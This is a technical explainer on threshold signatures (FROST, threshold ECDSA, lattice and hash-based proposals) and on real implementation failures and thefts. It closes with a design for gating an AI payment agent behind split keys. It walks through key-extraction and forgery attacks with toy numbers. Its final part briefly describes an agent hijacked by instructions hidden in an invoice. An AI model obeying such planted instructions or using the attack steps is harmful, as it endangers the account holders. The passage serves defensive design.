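Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify the method in enough detail for separately written programs to work together. The document, usually known as RFC 9591, comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force. It is informational, with a notice that it "is not a standard".

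RFC 9591, the specification for FROST threshold signatures, covers the two signing rounds, the hashes, the checks on incoming values, and five combinations of group and hash function. Two of these combinations produce signatures that ordinary software will accept as Ed25519 or Ed448, which are widely used Schnorr-type schemes, so a gate that already checks Ed25519 signatures needs no change.

Ordinary Ed25519 derives the nonce from the private key and the message, which protects a single signer from a bad random number generator. In a group, the same method would let one holder learn another's share. Holder 2 could ask holder 1 to sign the same invoice twice, changing only holder 2's own nonce the second time. Holder 1 would repeat the nonce 5 under a different challenge, and holder 2 could compute holder 1's share, 10, as above. Connolly and colleagues require fresh randomness for every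 nonce, and mix in the share in case the randomness is poor.

As in ChillDKG, the messages pass through a coordinator, which here adds up the partial results. The coordinator holds no secrets, and the claimed security holds even if an attacker controls it and k − 1 holders. The software that runs an AI agent could therefore coordinate signing for the agent's payment requests without being able to approve them, although it could block any request.

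Much of what a company would need lies outside the document:

- It leaves the choice of key generation to the user, and describes only a trusted dealer, in an appendix that includes Feldman's check.
- A signature fails if one of the chosen signers drops out or sends a bad partial result. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad one and start again with other holders. A separate protocol called ROAST wraps around FROST to keep signing despite such holders.
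- It gives no protection against quantum computers and does not hide who is signing with whom.
- It has no rules about which messages a holder should sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check each message, since a holder who signs whatever arrives adds nothing to the security of the key.

The last item matters most for approvals. FROST signs the full message rather than a hash of it, so a holder's device receives the whole invoice and can check the payee and amount against the company's rules before it responds.

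### Dividing by a number nobody knows

Many systems, including most cryptocurrencies, accept only ECDSA, a signature scheme descended from DSA. An ECDSA signature contains a number r derived from the public value of the nonce, together with

s = (hash + r × private key) / nonce.

The division makes this hard to share. If the holders' nonces are 5 and 9, the total nonce is 14, or 3 modulo 11. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, so the holders need two numbers that add up to 4. Inverting their own nonces doesn't produce them, since 5 and 9 are each other's inverses and still add up to 3.

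A standard trick is to multiply the nonce by a random number that nobody knows either. Suppose holder 1 picks 8 and holder 2 picks 5, which add up to 2 modulo 11. The holders jointly compute the product of the nonce and the random number, 3 × 2 = 6, and reveal it. The 6 reveals nothing about the 3 because the 2 is random. Anyone can compute the inverse of 6, which is also 2. Each holder multiplies their piece of the random number by this inverse, getting 5 and 10, which add up to 4. The holders now have pieces of the nonce's inverse, and nobody has seen the nonce.

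The difficult step is now the joint multiplication. Multiplying 5 + 9 by 8 + 5 produces four terms, two of which combine a secret of holder 1 with a secret of holder 2. Many protocols multiply such pairs, such as holder 1's 5 and holder 2's 5, using Paillier encryption, which lets people calculate with encrypted numbers. Holder 1 sends an encrypted 5. Without decrypting it, holder 2 multiplies it by 5, adds a random 6 and sends back the result, which holder 1 decrypts to get 31. Modulo 11, holder 1 keeps 31 as 9 and holder 2 keeps −6 as 5. These add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same as 5 × 5. The private key and the inverted nonce need the same treatment, since the formula for s multiplies them too. Because Paillier encryption uses ordinary large numbers rather than remainders modulo q, the holders also have to prove that the numbers they encrypted are not too large.

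An older approach multiplies the polynomials. The product of two lines is a parabola, so signing takes three holders even though two can recover the key.

In *Design and analysis of a distributed ECDSA signing service*, Groth and Shoup (2022) compare several recent protocols with their own, which they designed for the Internet Computer. In most of these protocols, the holders do the bulk of the work before any request arrives by preparing a stock of values, one for each future signature. When a message comes in, each holder broadcasts a single number. The protocols differ in what happens when a machine fails. Two stay secure no matter how many holders are dishonest, but one disconnected machine can halt them. Another two can finish a signature when some holders are missing, but they need every holder to prepare new values, so they stop when the stock runs out.

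Groth and Shoup's protocol avoids both problems, even when messages can take any length of time to arrive. It requires fewer than a third of the holders to be dishonest, which rules out a 2-of-3 key. A company that controls its own gate can avoid these difficulties by using Schnorr signatures, so ECDSA is worth the trouble only when someone else decides which signatures the gate accepts.

### The cost of one approval

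FROST messages are small. With Ed25519, each group element and exponent takes 32 bytes, so the cryptographic values have the following sizes when two holders sign.

| Step | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder to the coordinator | two nonce values | 64 bytes |
| Coordinator to each holder | number and two nonce values for each signer | 192 bytes, plus the message |
| Each holder to the coordinator | partial result | 32 bytes |
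| Coordinator to the gate | R and z | 64 bytes |

With ten signers, the second line grows to 960 bytes and the others stay the same. The computation is also light. Each holder does two exponentiations to make the nonce values and one per signer to work out R. With two signers, that makes four exponentiations per holder, and an ordinary processor can do thousands a second.

Most of the signing delay comes from the network. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between a holder and the coordinator, the two rounds take about 200 milliseconds, or 100 if the holders sent their nonce values in advance. Either delay is negligible when the holders are people who have to read an invoice on their phones, but it matters when they are servers checking hundreds of small payments a minute.

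ECDSA needs more computation and communication, mostly in the preparation. According to Groth and Shoup, Paillier encryption typically makes the basic unit of communication about ten times larger, and its exponentiations are much slower than those in the signature's own group. In the protocols they compare, the total traffic for each signature grows with the square of the number of holders. This growth hardly matters for three holders, but going from 10 to 40 makes the traffic sixteen times larger.

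### Attackers who choose their victims late

Most security proofs for threshold signatures, like Feldman's proof for his VSS scheme, assume that the attacker decides at the start which k − 1 holders to corrupt. A real attacker may watch the system before picking the most useful targets. Cryptographers call such an attacker adaptive.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, describe how an adaptive attacker might forge a signature using only the public values of the shares and k − 1 stolen shares. The toy key is so small that the attack works on it. The public values of shares 1 and 2 are 12 and 4. An attacker multiplies them to get 48, which is 2 modulo 23, and uses 2 as R in the forgery. The nonce behind this R is the sum of the two shares, which the attacker doesn't know.

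Call the private key a and the slope of the secret line b, so that the shares are a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b. A valid z has to equal

(a + b) + (a + 2b) + c × a = (c + 2)a + 3b.

If the challenge c is 1, this is 3a + 3b, which is three times holder 1's share. The attacker breaks into holder 1's machine, finds the share, 10, and computes z = 30, which is 8 modulo 11. The gate accepts, since 2^8 and 2 × 13 are both 3 modulo 23. If c is 5, z is seven times holder 2's share, and if c is 10, z is holder 3's share. Any other challenge is useless, and the attacker starts again with a different R. By waiting for the challenge before choosing which share to steal, the attacker can forge a signature with one stolen share instead of two, without any holder signing anything.

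For a real 2-of-3 key the danger is negligible, because there are still only three possible victims but about 2^256 possible challenges. The chance that a given challenge fits one of the victims is about 3 in 2^256. A fit becomes likely only when the number of possible sets of victims is comparable to the number of challenges, which takes hundreds of holders. With 1,024 holders and 512 break-ins, there are far more sets than challenges, so a suitable set will almost certainly exist.

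The attacker would still have to find it, and nobody knows whether that is feasible. Crites and Stewart call their attack plausible for this reason, and they have not forged a signature for a key of realistic size. They showed that anyone who could solve the search problem efficiently could forge signatures in FROST and many related schemes, even when the holders never run sessions in parallel. Any proof that these schemes are secure against an adaptive attacker with k − 1 break-ins must therefore assume that the search is hard.

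*On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, a companion paper by Crites, Katz, Komlo and colleagues, contains the best proofs so far. FROST is secure against an adaptive attacker who corrupts up to half of k − 1 holders, under the same assumption as the original proof. It is secure against an attacker who corrupts all k − 1 if a search problem similar to the one in the attack is hard and the attacker can only combine group elements in the usual ways. For some group sizes, this search problem is provably hard even when the attacker corrupts more than half.

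The attack works only if the shares' public values are published, which also lets a coordinator trace a bad partial result. The shares must also lie on a polynomial, and the result must be an ordinary Schnorr signature. Some newer schemes, such as Gargos and FROST-Mask, avoid the attack because they lack one of these features.

### Keys that have to outlast quantum computers

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and compute the private key 7 from the public key 13. Splitting the key would then be pointless, however well the holders guarded their shares. Shamir's secret sharing would remain secure because it doesn't rely on a hard problem, but Schnorr and ECDSA signatures would not. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 requires important US federal systems to switch to quantum-resistant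 signatures by the end of 2031.

The US government has standardized several replacements. One of them, ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. As in a Schnorr signature, the signer adds a random mask to a multiple of the key. But the numbers have to be small, and if a result falls outside a set range, the signer discards it and tries again, because publishing it would reveal something about the key. This is hard to do with ordinary Shamir shares because the weights that combine them are usually large, which makes the partial results large too. The holders also have to check whether their combined result is in range without showing each other any result they have to discard.

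Three teams have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mithril's subtitle is "Efficient Threshold ML-DSA from Secret Sharing with Short Shares", according to *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, an announcement by PQShield, which has a researcher on the Mithril team. The scheme therefore apparently changes the sharing to keep the numbers small. Porechna wrote in July 2026 that threshold lattice signatures are an active research area and less mature than threshold ECDSA. She works for a company that proposes an alternative design without threshold signatures, but the list of proposals is consistent with her view.

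SLH-DSA, another of the new standards, is built entirely from hash functions, which present a more fundamental obstacle. Schnorr signatures split easily because adding exponents corresponds to multiplying group elements. A good hash function has no such structure, so you can't use the hash of a sum to learn anything about the hashes of its parts. Porechna cites a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that rules out any threshold protocol that treats the hash function as a black box. The holders would have to compute the function's inner steps together on secret data, and hash-based signatures require a great many hashes. Kelsey, Lang and Lucks found a method that avoids this, but it needs either a trusted setup or a large amount of stored data prepared in advance. Porechna judges neither approach practical for companies that look after other people's assets. At least two teams have nevertheless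 submitted proposals for hash-based threshold signatures, called Haystack and TALH, to NIST.

### The NIST call

NIST published the final version of its call for threshold schemes on January 20, 2026. The call asks for threshold versions of cryptographic methods that NIST has standardized, such as ECDSA and ML-DSA, and for schemes it has not standardized. Teams must first submit a short preview write-up and give a talk. NIST held three rounds of these in 2026, and received 26 write-ups for the January round, 10 for the July round, and 24 for the September to October round.

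The submissions include FROST, Gargos and several other Schnorr schemes. At least seven include threshold ECDSA. Teams also proposed underlying tools, including a distributed key generation protocol called TORTL and a verifiable secret sharing scheme called PiVer. Several teams, including those behind Mithril and TALUS, have declared patents or patent applications that may cover their designs. The call states a strong preference for schemes with proven adaptive security, so the question Crites and Stewart raised has practical importance for FROST.

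After the preview stage, each team that continues has to submit a package with a full specification, open-source code, a report on experimental evaluation and notes on patents. As of late October 2026, NIST had not set deadlines for these packages, so the reports could not yet be used to compare the candidates' speed.

Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, plan to end the process with a period of public analysis and then a report, not a standard. The report will describe the submissions and may recommend further steps. NIST's separate notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

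## How deployed systems have failed

A system built on a split key can fail because of its cryptography, its code or the people who use it. A cryptographic failure is a flaw in the published method, like the one that let a dishonest holder forge signatures under the first version of FROST. A coding failure occurs when a program omits or changes a step of a sound method. A human failure occurs when people lose their shares, let someone steal them, or approve the wrong thing. None of the failures below came from a flaw in the mathematics of verifiable secret sharing (VSS). Most were coding failures, but the most expensive was a human failure.

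### Holder number 11

No holder may have position 0, because the height of the dealer's line there is the secret. Most programs avoid this by numbering the holders 1, 2, 3 and so on. Binance's tss-lib, a widely copied library for threshold signatures, instead used each participant's identification number as the position and rejected the number 0.

But positions count only modulo q, and in the toy group 11 is the same position as 0. A participant who registers as number 11 receives

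f(11) = 7 + 3 × 11 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11.

The cheat's share is the private key. It passes Feldman's check because it is on the dealer's line: 2^7 and 13 × 8^11 are both 13 modulo 23. Distributed key generation (DKG) is no safer, because the cheat receives every other holder's secret contribution and adds their own to get the whole key.

*Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2021, listed six affected projects. The projects also had a second bug. With q = 11, a participant who registers as number 12 has the same position as holder 1, so the formula for their weights divides by 12 − 1 = 11, which is zero modulo 11, and the program crashes. To fix both bugs, a program must reduce every number modulo q, then reject zeros and repeats. Five of the projects had done this by December 20. The sixth,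 Clover Network, had not replied.

A correct implementation of VSS would have prevented both bugs, since Shamir's scheme requires each holder to have a different, nonzero position. Trail of Bits blamed a lack of guidance for programmers. A search for Feldman's scheme, the most common kind of VSS, turned up little more than a Wikipedia article and the original 1987 paper.

### A threshold nobody agreed to

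In the earlier key generation example, holder 3 dealt shares from the line 1 + 8x. Suppose holder 3 uses 1 + 8x + x³ instead and publishes four commitments (2, 3, 1 and 2), while each of the others publishes two. The combined polynomial is now 7 + 3x + x³, with commitments 13, 8, 1 and 2.

| Holder | Combined share | 2^share modulo 23 | Value computed from the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
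| 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Every share passes its check, and the public key is still 13. But determining a polynomial of degree 3 takes four points, and there are only three holders. Holders 1 and 2 recover 2 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is 1 modulo 11. All three together, fitting a parabola, recover 3 × 0 − 3 × 10 + 10 = −20, which is 2 modulo 11. The key is 7, and no group of holders can sign with it.

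With a key of realistic size, only holder 3 would know the added term. Holder 3 could subtract it from everyone's shares and repair the key, or demand money to do so.

The defence is to count the commitments, as Feldman's scheme requires. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* lists ten implementations that didn't, including the reference implementation of FROST, maintained by Chelsea Komlo, one of FROST's designers. Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainers in January 2024. One of them, Trust Machines, added the missing line of code that October, according to *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*.

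Correctly implemented VSS prevents this failure too. The failure is fairly harmless for a new key, provided the holders make a test signature before any enforcement gate accepts the key. It could be much worse during resharing, because the key may already control something valuable and the old holders may have erased their shares. Trail of Bits found no resharing program with the bug. The company had first thought of the attack while reviewing code for Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange, but that code already counted the commitments.

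### Channels the proofs take for granted

Feldman's scheme assumes that all holders see the same commitments and that nobody else sees the shares. A library may leave the programmers who use it to ensure both conditions themselves, and they may not know that they have to.

Least Authority's *FROST Demo Security Audit Report* (2025) examined a program that the Zcash Foundation wrote to demonstrate its FROST library. When a trusted dealer created the key, the holders never compared the commitments they received. The dealer in the earlier example used this same gap to get holder 3 to accept a false share. The developers added warnings instead of a check, explaining that a real comparison requires a broadcast channel, which is complex to set up, and that the holders receive their files outside the program anyway. Least Authority agreed and marked the issue as resolved. That seems reasonable for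 a demonstration, but anyone who turns the program into a product has to add the comparison.

The auditors also found that importing a new contact could silently replace an existing contact's public key. An attacker could have used this to take an honest participant's place in a key generation session before the developers fixed it.

A Coinbase library had the opposite problem. Its DKG protocol prepared each holder's shares for sending without encrypting them. If a company sent them that way over an open network, an eavesdropper would see every share that holders sent to one another. In the honest version of the toy example, holder 1 sends a 4 to holder 2 and a 5 to holder 3. The eavesdropper can then compute holder 1's contribution, 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2. The same method gives 4 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3, and the three contributions add up to the key, 7. *Common Multi-Party Computation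 Pitfalls* reports that the maintainer responded that users should encrypt everything, because the method is secure only with a secure channel. Coinbase has since archived the library with a notice that nobody should use it.

Resharing adds a further danger. In 2021 Kudelski Security audited a library from the bank ING in which holders erased their old shares only after every participant had confirmed the new ones. Suppose four holders of a 3-of-4 key admit a fifth, who is dishonest. The newcomer confirms the new shares to two holders but reports a failure to the other two. The first two erase their old shares, while the other two keep theirs and discard the new ones. Neither pair has enough shares to sign, and the pairs can't combine their shares because they belong to different polynomials. The newcomer's share would give the first pair the third share it needs, so the newcomer can blackmail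 everyone.

The holders need to agree on whether the handover succeeded. Checking shares more carefully would not help, since every share here is valid. ChillDKG uses signed confirmations to solve the same agreement problem for key generation.

### Proofs that proved nothing

The most damaging coding failures have been in threshold ECDSA, where holders must multiply secrets without revealing them. VSS does not cover this step, so holders with valid shares can still leak them when they sign.

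In the common designs, holder 1 encrypts a secret number x and proves to holder 2 that it is not too large. As part of the proof, holder 1 publishes

h₁^x × h₂^t modulo N,

where t is random and holder 2 chose h₁, h₂ and N during setup. This has the same form as Pedersen's commitments. In the toy group, the commitment 2^7 × 3^4 = 18 hid the 7 completely. But if holder 2 had managed to put 1 in place of 3, the commitment would be 2^7 × 1^4 = 13, and the table of powers gives away the 7. At realistic sizes, holder 2, who also chooses N, can pick one for which logarithms are easy.

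Holder 2 therefore has to prove during setup that h₁ is a power of h₂. This is true when h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 3, since 3^7 is 2 modulo 23. It is false when h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, since every power of 1 is 1. Like the test by Chaum and colleagues, the proof has many rounds, and a cheat can pass each one only by guessing a coin toss. Here the tosses come from a hash of the numbers that the prover has published.

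In 2023, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, showed how to fake this proof in nine implementations. They called the attacks TSSHOCK. The programs had gone wrong in different ways:

- Multichain's library ran too few rounds. A cheat can prepare for a particular sequence of coin tosses, compute the hash, and start again if the tosses come out differently. With 80 rounds this is hopeless, but with one round it takes about two attempts.
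- Libraries from Axelar, ING and ZenGo replaced the rounds with a single one that used a huge number c instead of a coin. A cheat who sets h₂ = h₁^e needs the logarithm 1/e, which does not exist if e is chosen suitably. The answer requires only c/e, however, and that is a whole number whenever c is a multiple of e. The cheat retries until it is.
- Six libraries, including tss-lib and Multichain's, joined the published numbers with a separator before hashing them, but did not record where each number ended. If the separator is 0, the lists (5, 505) and (505, 5) both become 50505 and produce the same coin tosses. A cheat can prepare one number that passes when the coin shows heads and another that passes when it shows tails, look at the tosses, and only then decide on the order.

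In eight of the nine implementations, one dishonest participant in the setup needed only one or two signatures to compute the whole private key. Nguyen and colleagues tested their attacks by emptying the wallets in a development environment. The repairs are short, and programs should record the length of every number they hash, run at least 80 rounds, and avoid shortcuts that are not in the published protocol.

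Verichains, a security company that employs several of the researchers, says that most implementations were vulnerable despite multiple audits. The claim comes from the discoverers themselves, but the list of affected projects makes it believable.

BitForge, a separate vulnerability discovered the same year, involved the Paillier keys that holders use to encrypt the numbers they multiply. If a program failed to reject a key built from small factors, a dishonest holder could learn the remainder of another holder's share after division by each factor. A few of these remainders are enough to determine the share. For example, the only share below 15 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5 is 10. Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* reports that the network blocked both attacks months before they became public, thanks to some defensive programming and a private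 warning from Fireblocks, the company that found BitForge.

### Old flaws in THORChain, 2026

The nodes of THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, jointly hold the keys to its vaults. THORChain (2026) reported that on May 15 an attacker took about $10.7 million from one of five vaults, two days after joining the network as a node operator. In its second report, THORChain traced the theft to three flaws in its threshold ECDSA code. Each was minor by itself, and all three had been in the code since the network's early use of the protocol.

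THORChain had been warned before the attack. It was on the list of six in 2021, when it fixed the zero-position bug, and on the TSSHOCK list in 2023. According to Blockworks, the pseudonymous developer Banteg found that THORChain was running an old copy of tss-lib without the security patches that the original had since received. In Banteg's reconstruction, the attack began when the malicious node introduced a bad key during setup.

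VSS would not have prevented this theft, but restricting who could become a holder or using a different signature scheme might have. The attacker had to become a holder first, which is harder in a company that appoints three known people than in a network that admits new operators. Vaults with a different signature scheme, such as those for Solana, were never exposed, which supports the case for Schnorr signatures where the owner of the enforcement gate has a choice.

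Replacing Paillier encryption with another method of multiplying does not remove the risk. *Devious Transfer*, by Frenkel, Kogan and Riva, describes two flaws in libraries that use oblivious transfer for this purpose, both of which let an attacker extract the key. *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched*, by the wallet company Dfns, describes a missing check in a library for one of the newer Paillier-based protocols. Both reports were published so that users could update, but as THORChain found, a patch does not protect anyone still running an old copy.

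### Stolen shares at Chainflip

Chainflip, the exchange whose code was written more carefully than that of ten others, lost money in November 2026 for a different reason. Its vault key was split among 150 machines, called validators, and any 100 could sign. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), an attacker used stolen shares to take about $12.6 million from its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. The signatures were valid, but the attacker had made them elsewhere, without any request from the network.

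Chainflip's first report, two days after the theft, did not explain how the attacker got the shares. If the system worked as designed, the attacker needed at least 100. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026; the loss in the headline is an early estimate) reports that Chainflip changed its key every three days and had last done so about two and a half days before the theft. Frequent changes do little against a thief who stays on the machines and reads each new share as it arrives, or who gets into many machines at once through something they have in common.

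VSS does not protect the key from a thief who obtains k shares, because it guarantees that any k shares recover the key.

Every Chainflip withdrawal carries a serial number, which normally goes up by one and had reached about 315,000. The attacker's withdrawal had a 39-digit serial number, and the vault accepted it. The Block cites the data firm Bitquery, which found that this was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. A stricter enforcement gate would have refused the withdrawal, although an attacker who knew the rule could have used the next number.

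### A lost key and a void election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers through Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. For the 2025 election, three trustees each held one part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts. This prevented any two trustees from reading ballots together, but it also meant that losing one part would make the result impossible to decrypt. In November, the association announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part. It declared the election void and held another.

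In Pedersen's DKG protocol, the holders of the toy key deal one another shares of their parts with a threshold of two. If the trustees had done the same, the other two could have reconstructed the lost part.

For the repeat election, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold, accepting that two trustees could now decrypt ballots without the third. The original election failed because of the choice of k and n, not because of bad shares or a dishonest dealer, so using VSS to create a 3-of-3 key would not have prevented the failure.

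### Approving the wrong thing

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit protected the wallet with multisignature approval, which required several people to sign with separate keys, and the thieves did not steal any of those keys. Instead, they broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the signers were approving a change to the wallet's code that gave the thieves control of it.

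VSS was not involved. A threshold signature would have made no difference, because holders who believe they are approving a routine transfer will produce a valid signature whether they use separate keys or shares of one key. Requiring more signers would not have helped much, because they all relied on the same page for their information.

Threshold signing programs can have the same weakness. Least Authority found that holders in the FROST demonstration signed whatever message the coordinator sent them. The developers added a prompt that displays the message and asks for consent. This helps only if the holder can understand the message and the device displays the one it will actually sign.

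Showing a holder only the hash of a message is worse, and with some protocols it permits forgery. Dfns warns of this for ECDSA when holders prepare nonces in advance and sign hashes without seeing the messages. Suppose the prepared nonce is 3, whose public value is 2^3 = 8, and an attacker wants a signature on a payment that the holders would refuse, whose hash is 5. The attacker squares 8 to get 18 modulo 23, which is the public value of the nonce 6. Reducing 18 modulo 11 gives r = 7. The attacker then asks the holders to sign the hash 5 × 8 / 7, which is 1 modulo 11.

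The holders compute s = (1 + 8 × 7) / 3, which is 8 modulo 11. The attacker multiplies this by 7 / (8 × 2) and gets 9. The gate accepts the pair 7 and 9 because the key's owner would have produced the same pair for the payment with the nonce 6, since (5 + 7 × 7) / 6 = 9. If each holder had required a message and hashed it themselves, the attacker would have needed a harmless message whose hash is exactly 1, which nobody can find for hashes of normal length.

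A signature can also be valid for a purpose the holders never intended. On the NEAR network, one shared key could both sign any text a user supplied and certify that a transaction had taken place on another blockchain. A user could submit a description of a transaction as ordinary text, then present the resulting signature as a certificate. According to *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, NEAR's developers ended this in February 2026 by giving every key a stated purpose and refusing requests that do not match it. A company could make the same mistake by using its payment key to sign delivery receipts.

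## Using a split key to govern what an AI agent may do

The company with the invoice agent can now split its signing key so that no one person controls it. It still has to decide what a signature approves, who holds the shares, and how often the agent must wait for their approval.

### One payment from request to execution

The agent reads an invoice from a paper supplier and tries to pay it. It can reach the account only through the gate, so its software fills in a request.

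| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | pay an invoice |
| Payee | Northfield Paper, account ending 4410 |
| Amount | 3,800.00 US dollars |
| Invoice | number 7716, with a hash of the document |
| Expires | 3 December 2026, 14:30 |
| One-time number | 58211 |

Every request uses the same layout, because the signature depends on a hash of the request. If the agent's software wrote "$3,800" and the gate's software wrote "3800.00 USD", the hashes would differ, and the gate would reject a payment that everyone had approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for transactions by people, organisations and agents. The protocol also puts each transaction into a standard form, and approvers approve its exact hash.

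The coordinator sends the request to holders 1 and 2. Each holder's device looks up the invoice and the supplier's account number in the company's own records, and compares the amount with the company's limits. It should not rely on copies from the agent, because an agent that has been tricked into paying a false invoice will offer that same invoice as evidence. Holders who are satisfied return partial signatures. In the earlier signing example, where the public key was 13 and the hash was 4, the partial signatures were 8 and 1, and the finished signature was R = 8 and z = 9.

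The gate hashes the request it receives and checks the signature against the result. If the agent had added a zero to the amount after the holders approved the request, the hash would change, say from 4 to 6. The gate would then reject the request because 8 × 13^6 is 2 modulo 23, while 2^9 is 6 modulo 23.

The agent could still send the same approved request twice, so the gate keeps a list of the one-time numbers it has seen and refuses repeats. (These numbers are public and unrelated to the secret nonces that the holders use in signing.) The gate has to record the number before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before recording the number, the agent could resend the request and the supplier would be paid twice. If it records the number first and then crashes, the invoice may go unpaid, and the holders have to approve a new request. The expiry time stops the agent from using an approval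 months later, and it lets the gate delete old numbers.

All this works because the company wrote the gate. On a blockchain, somebody else usually wrote the code that moves the money, and it checks only the fields its author provided for. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of agents' mandates with the terms that different kinds of wallet signature enforce for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. In a common method called x402, the agent attaches a signed payment authorization to a web request, and a third party submits the authorization to the blockchain. The token's code checks the payer, payee, amount, time window and one-time number, but not which order the payment is for or who is submitting it.

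If a merchant also checks only the payee and the amount, the first omission lets one payment pass for either of two orders at the same price. In a sample of 2,674 such payments, You and colleagues found that 40.1% overlapped in time with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. The second omission, present in 98.7% of the 26,653 authorizations in their full sample, lets anyone who obtains a signature submit it. A thief cannot redirect the money, but can delay the payment, or submit it first so that the intended submitter's attempt fails.

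The signer can close the first gap by using a hash of the order's terms as the one-time number, which requires no change to the token. The merchant can then recompute the number to see which order the payment belongs to. You et al. tried to use payments for the wrong order under 300 random mandates. All 300 attempts succeeded with random one-time numbers, and none succeeded with hashed terms.

Restricting who may submit the payment is harder and usually requires a separate contract that receives the money and forwards it to the merchant. When You and colleagues tested this with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed the forwarding contract's address but did not name the merchant. A holder cannot check the payee from that screen and is in much the same position as Bybit's signers were.

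### Who should hold the shares

Any two holders of a 2-of-3 key can sign, so the company has to be comfortable with each pair signing without the third holder. One of the holders may be a policy checker, a program that keeps a share and uses it only for requests that fit written rules.

| Holders | Who signs routine payments | What the other pairs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Three employees | any two of them | the same |
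| User, agent, policy checker | agent and checker | user and checker can act without the agent; user and agent can overrule the checker |
| User, employer, agent's provider | user and provider | user and employer can act without the provider; employer and provider can act without the user |

The second arrangement lets routine payments go through without a human, but if an attacker hijacks the agent, only the checker can stop a bad payment. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, such as an invoice. The agent will then sign whatever the attacker wants, and a bug in the checker exposes the whole account.

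To fix this, the company needs a second key, held only by people. The gate could accept signatures under the first key for payments up to $5,000 and require signatures under the second for anything larger. With the first key alone, the gate could not enforce a rule that large payments need the user, because a threshold signature does not reveal which two holders made it.

An agent can also work without a share. *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents* (Reis and Santos, 2025) describes a design from the company Nillion in which the agent has only a login key for a network of signing nodes. The user sets limits on amounts, assets, addresses and times, and the nodes sign requests within those limits. Someone who breaks into the agent's server can make requests but cannot steal a share. This seems the better default, since giving the agent a share creates another target for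 attackers and adds no judgement about whether a payment is sensible.

A designer may still want to require the agent's consent, for example because it has inspected the goods. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for insuring work done by agents, would release payment only when the assistant agent and either its human user or an underwriter have signed. It counts separate signatures rather than shares of one key. An ordinary 2-of-3 key could not enforce this rule, because the human and the underwriter could sign without the agent. A 2-of-2 key can, if the human and the underwriter hold the same share. In the toy group, the agent would hold 10 and the other two would both hold 2. The agent and either of the others would have two points on the line, while the human and the underwriter together would have only one.

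In the third arrangement, the agent's provider can safely keep a share as long as neither the user nor the employer stores theirs on its servers. If the provider hosts the agent, runs the policy checker and keeps both of their shares, an intruder in its systems can sign alone. On a blockchain, the company may be unable to recover from this, because the ability to sign directly confers control over the assets there and nobody can reverse a finished transaction (Algithami, 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*).

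### Approving actions, mandates or rules

So far, the holders have approved every payment separately. If two people each spend 30 seconds on a request, the work adds up as follows.

| What the holders approve | Approvals a day | Approvers' time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| Risky actions only | 20 | 20 minutes |
| One mandate | 1 | 1 minute |

If three holders shared the first workload equally, each would spend eleven hours a day on it. They would stop reading the requests long before they reached eleven hours, and the second signature would then add little protection. Approving every action is realistic only if the agent acts rarely or most of the holders are programs.

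With a mandate, the holders sign once, and the gate then checks each payment against the mandate's terms. For example, a mandate might let the agent pay suppliers on an approved list for a week. The terms have to limit total spending, because an agent limited only to $5,000 per payment could still spend $10 million a day by making 2,000 payments. The gate also has to keep a running count of what the agent has spent, because the signature can't track this. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) gives the example of a program that lets an agent spend up to 10 dollar-backed tokens a day on cloud services and sends anything beyond that to the user for approval.

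A limit of "up to ten dollars" can also permit more than the user intended. You et al. point out that a user who wants to make one payment of ten tokens may instead sign an allowance of ten, which also permits two payments of five. A mandate therefore has to state whether it covers a single purchase or several within a budget.

A signed mandate needs separate software to enforce it. *HDP* (2026), for example, defines a format for recording what a human has authorized an agent to do, but leaves enforcement to other software. In its current version, several people approve in sequence. A planned extension would use threshold signatures to let them approve at the same time.

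In the third use of the key, the holders sign the rules that govern the agent, such as the list of suppliers or the limit above which a human must approve a payment. This happens rarely but has the widest effect. A thief who can change the limit from $5,000 to $5 million does not need to forge any payments, because the agent's own requests will pass without human approval.

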